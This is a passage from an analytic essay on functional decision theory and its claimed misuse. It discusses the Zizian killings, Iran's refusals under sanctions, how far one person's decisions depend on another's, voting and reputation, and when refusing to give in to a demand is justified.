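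The circle also held that animals matter about as much as humans, a view that makes nearly everyone complicit in mass killing. A pamphlet for the 2019 protest included the line "Good will destroy hell and punish all those who would build it". The site's author takes this as a threat against non-vegans who work towards a future shaped by AI, and says that LaSota privately favored "Nuremberg Trials" for meat eaters. He reports that members dismissed ordinary moral arguments as struggles for power.

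These beliefs could make it much easier to use a theory about bargaining to justify violence. If most people are irredeemably bad, harming them may not count against an action. If the whole social order is a crime, a request for rent or an order to step out of a car is one more act of coercion. FDT can't correct either belief, but neither can CDT. Such beliefs also don't lead to violence by themselves. Many vegans regard slaughterhouses as an atrocity and would never hurt anyone.

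The evidence for this explanation is mixed. The circle wrote the pamphlet and parts of the blog years before the killings. The figures about good people come from a hostile summary, and the remark about trials comes from a private exchange reproduced on the site. In her letter, Zajko complained that the press had portrayed her and her friends as "Satan's lapdogs" and the Manson Family combined.

The last explanation is isolation and group pressure. *The Zizians* accuses LaSota of urging people to leave their families, friends and lovers, and quotes a blogger, Jay, who says LaSota tried to break up a happy marriage so that one partner could spend more time saving the world. LaSota encouraged recruits to live on her boat and to adopt separate names for the two halves of their brains. She also taught them to try sleeping with one hemisphere at a time, which in practice meant going without proper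 sleep. Citing an unnamed acquaintance, *The Zizians* blames this practice and LaSota for one member's suicide in 2018. LaSota wrote that the person had not followed the practice correctly.

Other sources support some of this. A CFAR employee told reporters that LaSota sought out vulnerable, isolated people. Bauckholt, who had won a gold medal at an international programming contest and worked as a trader in New York, reportedly cut off her friends in the autumn of 2023, and Youngblut did the same in May 2024. People who spend their days only with others who share a doctrine hear few objections to it, and have nobody to tell them that a landlord's demand for rent is not blackmail.

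Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, proposed a general version of this explanation in 2023. He suggested that people in and around the rationalist community who did reckless or terrible things were mostly trying to fit in with those closest to them, and that pressure to conform can change what people are willing to do far more than they expect. If he is right, a group could reach extremes through almost any set of ideas, and decision theory happened to be the one available to these people.

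This would explain better than the theory alone why so few people were involved. But outsiders can call any close group of friends a cult, and the people concerned deny that LaSota led them. They also had other reasons to draw together. Police had arrested four of them because of a false report, and Borhanian was dead. Zajko and LaSota are said to have bonded over "mutual grief and desire for justice" after her death. People in that position might feel hostile to the outside world even if nobody had manipulated them.

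The four explanations don't exclude one another. Isolation may have protected a crude version of the theory from criticism, while the moral beliefs may have led members to see others as enemies. The distortion of the theory is the best established on present evidence, because anyone can compare the doctrine with the theory without knowing what the defendants were thinking. That comparison doesn't show how far the distortion contributed to any death. The moral beliefs and the isolation have at least some support in the circle's writings and the recollections of people who knew its members. The claim that FDT, correctly applied, led to the killings is the weakest, because it requires opponents who predicted the circle's policy and would have been deterred by it.

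### Responsibility for misuse

The comments under Habryka's post included an exchange about whether an idea is to blame for its misuse. That question has two parts, and the first is whether the misuse shows that the idea is false. It clearly doesn't. Someone who miscalculates the odds and loses her savings at cards hasn't shown that probability theory is wrong. FDT may well be wrong, but the reasons for thinking so come from problems such as Bomb, where the agent applies the theory correctly.

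The other question is whether those who spread the idea should have foreseen the misuse and done more to prevent it. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote that an agent should pay a blackmailer whose predictions are not accurate enough, but only in a brief aside to a story about a perfect predictor, and a reader who remembers only the story will learn a much broader lesson. Those who teach the story could easily include the exception. People who recommend a policy of defiance can also say that most of the demands an ordinary person faces, such as bills, court dates and traffic stops, do not come from someone who has studied her decision procedure.

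It would be unfair to ask for much more than that. Writers can't anticipate every belief a reader will combine with their own, and nobody who read the FDT paper in 2017 would have guessed that it might come up in connection with a dispute over trailers. Critics within the rationalist community also acted before most outsiders had heard of LaSota. CFAR stopped inviting her to its events after staff raised concerns, and critics used the warning site to tell people to stay away from her.

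Yudkowsky faced a small version of the problem in February 2025, when the man accused of murdering Lind dictated a long statement to reporters from jail. The man addressed it to Yudkowsky and described himself as a former follower. Yudkowsky declined to read it, saying, "Audience should not be a reward for crime." Refusing harmed no one. It couldn't help Lind, and it may have meant missing some evidence about the accused man's motives, but it might discourage someone else from killing to get attention. A follower of CDT could accept that reason too, because future criminals could learn of the refusal from the news.

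## Iran, and whether the theories apply to people and states

Governments employ many people to forecast how foreign states will react to pressure, whereas nobody in Vallejo or Vermont seems to have studied how LaSota's circle would respond before confronting it. International politics therefore looks like a better place to find the conditions that FDT requires. *Iran and FDT*, a 2026 LessWrong post, treats Iran as the closest real example of a state that never gives in to threats, and examines why it has fared so badly.

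### Iran's record

If a state never capitulates, rational opponents should eventually stop threatening it. Yet sanctions and bombing have devastated Iran's economy, many of its richest and most talented citizens have left, and it depends on weak and disreputable allies. The post's first explanation for this is that refusal deters only an opponent who calculates and remembers. The US presidency changes hands every four or eight years, and a new administration that knows little about Iran may convince itself that Iran will give in this time. Iran then loses part of the deterrence it earned by earlier refusals, and refusing again only brings more punishment.

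The post also argues that Iran never chose its policy the way FDT describes. The policy grew out of revolutionary ideology and the memory of the 1953 coup, and the ruling faction might not survive if it appeared to submit to the United States. This matters less than the post suggests, because an opponent forecasting Iran's answer doesn't need to know whether it comes from principle or from domestic politics. A government that can't concede without risking its survival should be easier to predict than one that has merely resolved not to. But the constraint harms Iran when an opponent would press it whatever it did, because Iran can't make an exception and concede.

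The post's most damaging point is that Iran's adversaries have real interests at stake in its nuclear program and its armed allies abroad, so they are not simply blackmailers. Bombing an enrichment plant serves those interests even if it doesn't change Iran's choices, so it isn't a threat by the test of what the other side would want to do anyway. Sanctions are closer to a threat because they also hurt the countries that impose them and work largely by changing Iran's choices.

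Two states may be able to trade when each wants something from the other. Suppose the United States gains 10 from limits on enrichment and Iran loses 4 by accepting them, while Iran gains 8 from the lifting of sanctions and the United States loses 3 by lifting them. The trade leaves the United States better off by 7 and Iran by 4. If Iran refuses every demand that comes with pressure, it gives up its gain of 4. FDT doesn't recommend this, since an agent can ignore threats and still accept bargains that benefit both sides.

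Iran has not refused everything. AP's *US–Iran nuclear timeline* covers an earlier nuclear deal that collapsed. In June 2026, less than four months into a war with the United States and Israel, Iran signed an interim agreement. According to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026), the draft required Iran to at least dilute its enriched uranium, while the United States would waive sanctions without permanently ending them. The Citizen's *US waives Iran sanctions* reported that the first waiver was for 60 days and that the attacks on Iran and Lebanon had killed thousands. It also dates the first round of US and Israeli air strikes to 2025, so the post's "decades of sanctions and bombing" is right only about the sanctions.

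The agreement didn't bring Iran lasting safety. Xinhua's *Trump says U.S. no longer seeking agreement with Iran* (2026) reported that on 1 December President Trump said he no longer wanted a deal because Iran had not done what it was supposed to do. Three days later, according to Heute's *USA suchen Ausweg aus Iran-Konflikt*, Iran's president said his country was still ready for dialogue. Iran's record mixes refusal and concession, so it can't show how a policy of pure refusal would have turned out. The post makes an untestable comparison between the real Iran and an imaginary one that hired lobbyists and, like China under Deng Xiaoping, looked harmless until it was strong.

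A reader replied that FDT recommends refusal only against sufficiently good simulators whose behavior depends on their simulation of you, a condition that "almost never applies". The reader added that the people of dath ilan, the fictional society in *planecrash*, do follow a rule of never giving in, but that this rule isn't FDT and the novel doesn't fully explain it. The reader is right that Iran is not a counterexample to FDT. If American administrations press Iran about equally hard whatever they expect it to do, FDT advises Iran to concede whenever conceding is less harmful to it than the punishment. But the reader overstates the need for simulation, because a well-informed diplomat can forecast a government's answer without simulating anyone. This defense also limits FDT, because if the conditions almost never hold, the theory's best-known advice has almost no use outside thought experiments.

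The people who choose Iran's policy also don't bear most of the harm it causes. A ruling faction that puts its own survival above its citizens' welfare may serve its goals very well by refusing.

### How far one person's choice depends on another's

Wei Dai, who originated UDT, doubts that the theories make much difference when people apply them to each other. In 2025 Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company Anthropic who also funds AI safety work, conceded on LessWrong that "the FDT perspective" supported a criticism of his investment. He later explained that he was using the term loosely, to mean thinking about policies and how they would apply to everyone in his reference class, the people relevantly like him. Dai, who had turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic, replied that he did not endorse using FDT or UDT in this way. His best guess was that humans have minimal "logical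 correlation" with each other, so LDT gives them much the same advice as CDT. He said he relied mostly on standard game theory and common-sense ethics, and had declined to invest mainly to avoid signaling approval of the company or acquiring a conflict of interest.

Two people's choices are correlated in this sense only if the same reasoning settles both, as it does for the two calculators. But two people considering an investment also bring their own attitudes to risk, ethical convictions and opinions of the founders. Dai suspects that for a typical human decision, the group whose choices are correlated in this way is tiny, "basically just copies of oneself in other possible universes". Nobody has worked out the mathematics, and he isn't sure that anyone can.

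A shared culture or reading list may not help much. Suppose a decision depends on five separate judgements, and two people who have read the same books agree on each one 80 per cent of the time. They agree on all five only about a third of the time. They may still make the same choice, but often for different reasons, in which case a change in one person's reasoning would not change the other's choice. Dai and Tallinn, for example, both worry about AI and know these theories, yet they made opposite decisions about the same company. Another participant in the discussion argued that someone who cooperates only because of FDT can influence only those who would cooperate for the same reason, because everyone else would act the same way regardless.

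One reader objected that dependence should come in degrees, and that a version of FDT that allowed for this would give roughly the advice people expect. Even slight dependence can matter if enough is at stake. In an example on Arbital, two players in a prisoner's dilemma each get 100 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 101 and the other player gets 0. Let c be the probability that the other player's choice mirrors the agent's, and suppose that otherwise he does what he would have done anyway. Cooperating is better for her if c is above 1 per cent. With the baron's and countess's payoffs of 3, 1, 5 and 0 (without the bombs), c has to be above a third at the very least.

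When other people's choices depend only weakly on an agent's policy, that dependence can still support cooperation that requires little sacrifice. It gives far less support to ruinous defiance, because an agent who risks losing a thousand times what she hopes to save needs threats to depend almost perfectly on her policy. Someone who thinks Dai is too pessimistic therefore has a better argument for being generous to strangers than for fighting them.

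### Voters, friends and reputations

Arbital treats dependence between people's decisions as more plausible, and its main example is voting. Suppose a million people vote and the result is worth a billion dollars. If the margin is more than one vote, no individual vote made a difference, so on Arbital's account of CDT no voter can take credit for the result. An LDT voter may instead reason that she and 50,000 others voted the same way for the same reason. If the margin was 30,000 votes (3 per cent), she can conclude that they decided the election together and that each voter's share of the result's value is about $20,000.

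This contrast depends on assigning credit after the count. Suppose that, before the count, the margin is equally likely to fall anywhere within 50,000 votes either way. A single vote then has about one chance in 100,000 of deciding the result, so it is worth about $10,000 on average, and CDT already recommends casting it. A group of 1,000 votes has about one chance in 100, which is worth $10 million, or again $10,000 each. Dependence between the votes therefore gives a further reason to vote only to someone who ignores other people's benefits and costs, since she gets the effect of a thousand votes for the trouble of casting one. But most people vote from habit, duty or party loyalty, so a voter persuaded by LDT may share her reasoning with very few of them.

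Arbital also cites an experiment by Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote to twenty friends inviting them to play a prisoner's dilemma with many players. Each cooperator would receive $3 from every other cooperator and nothing from defectors. Each defector would receive $5 from every cooperator and $1 from every other defector. Everyone would get $57 if they all cooperated and $19 if they all defected. Hofstadter hinted that the players were all about equally bright and could expect one another to reason alike. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, though Arbital accidentally swaps the two numbers.

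Arbital infers from this that a typical early respondent might think of about two of the remaining thirteen players as correlated with her, which it acknowledges is too few to make cooperating worthwhile. If four players would have cooperated anyway, she would need at least eight others to be correlated with her. The accurate forecast is also poor evidence of dependence between players, because a pollster can predict an election from a sample even if no voter's reasoning is connected to another's.

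Reputation is a more convincing case. People do forecast what their acquaintances will do, and Arbital suggests viewing a reputation as public knowledge that someone acts on a particular algorithm. How much this adds to CDT depends on how others make their forecasts:

| What the forecast is based on | What refusing now can achieve under CDT | What FDT adds |
|---|---|---|
| Her past conduct | It discourages later demands, if people hear of it | Something, if the same policy produced her earlier choices |
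| Statistics about people like her | Almost nothing | Nothing, unless those people decide by the same reasoning |
| A good model of how she reasons | Nothing, if no one will hear of it | A reason to refuse, if the model is accurate enough |

Most human forecasts probably mix all of these, with past conduct counting most. According to Arbital, LDT's advice should be "extremely similar" to CDT's in most of everyday life, because people are uncertain how others decide. This position is closer to Dai's than Arbital's examples suggest. Arbital adds that nobody has formally analyzed the prisoner's dilemma for LDT agents with uncertain beliefs about each other, which is the version people actually play.

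LDT also has no proof yet that its agents resist blackmail in general. Arbital describes a clever opponent in the Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma who will press Nuke unless the agent's policy is to cooperate unconditionally. An agent who applies the LDT formula as written finds that unconditional cooperation has the best result, so she gives in. According to Arbital, a finished theory should avoid this, but deriving one remains an open problem. LDT's developers therefore do not claim to have proved that never giving in is wise.

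### Refusing without LDT

CDT alone can justify many sensible refusals, because refusing now affects what people do later. Arbital's example is a central bank that wants markets to believe it won't rescue reckless lenders. Once a large lender is about to fail, rescuing it looks much more convenient, and the benefits of having seemed firm are in the past.

To see when firmness pays, suppose a rescue costs $10 billion and a collapse costs $30 billion. If there will only ever be one crisis, CDT recommends the rescue. But lenders who count on a rescue take more risks. Let n be the number of further crises the central bank's director expects if they go on doing so, and s the probability that letting this lender fail would teach the others to be careful. Refusing costs an extra $20 billion now and saves s · n · $10 billion later on average, so it is better when

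s · n > 2

If she expects nine more crises, she should refuse as long as the chance that this will change the lenders' behavior is above 22 per cent. Her refusal would affect them causally, so she needn't assume that anyone has modeled her reasoning.

This argument fails when no later crises remain. If everyone knows that a crisis is the last one, CDT recommends a rescue. Lenders can foresee that, so refusing a rescue in the crisis before it won't convince them that the director will refuse in the last one, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier crisis. In practice nobody knows which crisis will be the last, and lenders may suspect that the director is just stubborn, so some deterrence usually survives. Deterrence is weaker if she is about to retire, because her successor may decide differently, which lowers s. If she cares only about her own term, n is zero. Iran has the opposite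 difficulty, because the officials in Washington who learn from its actions will soon leave office.

LDT can recommend refusing even in the last crisis, if the lenders worked out how the director would decide before taking their risks. According to Arbital, markets can be extremely good at predicting this, and might even tell from her face what she secretly expects to do. With these costs, refusing is the better policy if lenders get into trouble less than a third as often under a firm director as under a soft one. This condition is far easier to meet than the one for refusing a blackmailer who threatens ruin over a small sum. However, a collapse also harms employees and savers who took no risks. In an early crisis, the director can tell them that she is protecting others like them from later crises, but in the last one she can only say that a softer director would have made their misfortune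 more likely.

### What someone who cites the theories would have to show

A person needs FDT to defend a harmful act only when its future effects don't already justify it. She then has to establish several facts about the other party that thought experiments, such as the blackmail story in *Stop doing decision theory without metaphysics*, simply stipulate. Outside a story, she would have to show that:

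1. The other party forecast her response before acting. An official who sends everyone the same demand has made no forecast about her.
2. The forecast depended on how she makes decisions, and not merely on her nationality, her job or what she had done before.
3. He would have left her alone if he had expected her to resist. This is doubtful if he had reasons of his own to act, or wanted to make an example of those who resist.
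4. He seldom enough mistakes people who would resist for people who would yield, given how much harm resistance does, including harm to others.

A shopkeeper might meet some of these conditions when a gang demands $500 a month and threatens to burn down his shop if he refuses. The gang's members may know him well, and because arson attracts the police, they would rather threaten people who will pay. But gangs also burn shops to frighten other shopkeepers, and his willingness to refuse would not deter a gang with that aim. If a family sleeps above the shop, he needs good evidence that this gang would be deterred, and he is unlikely to have it.
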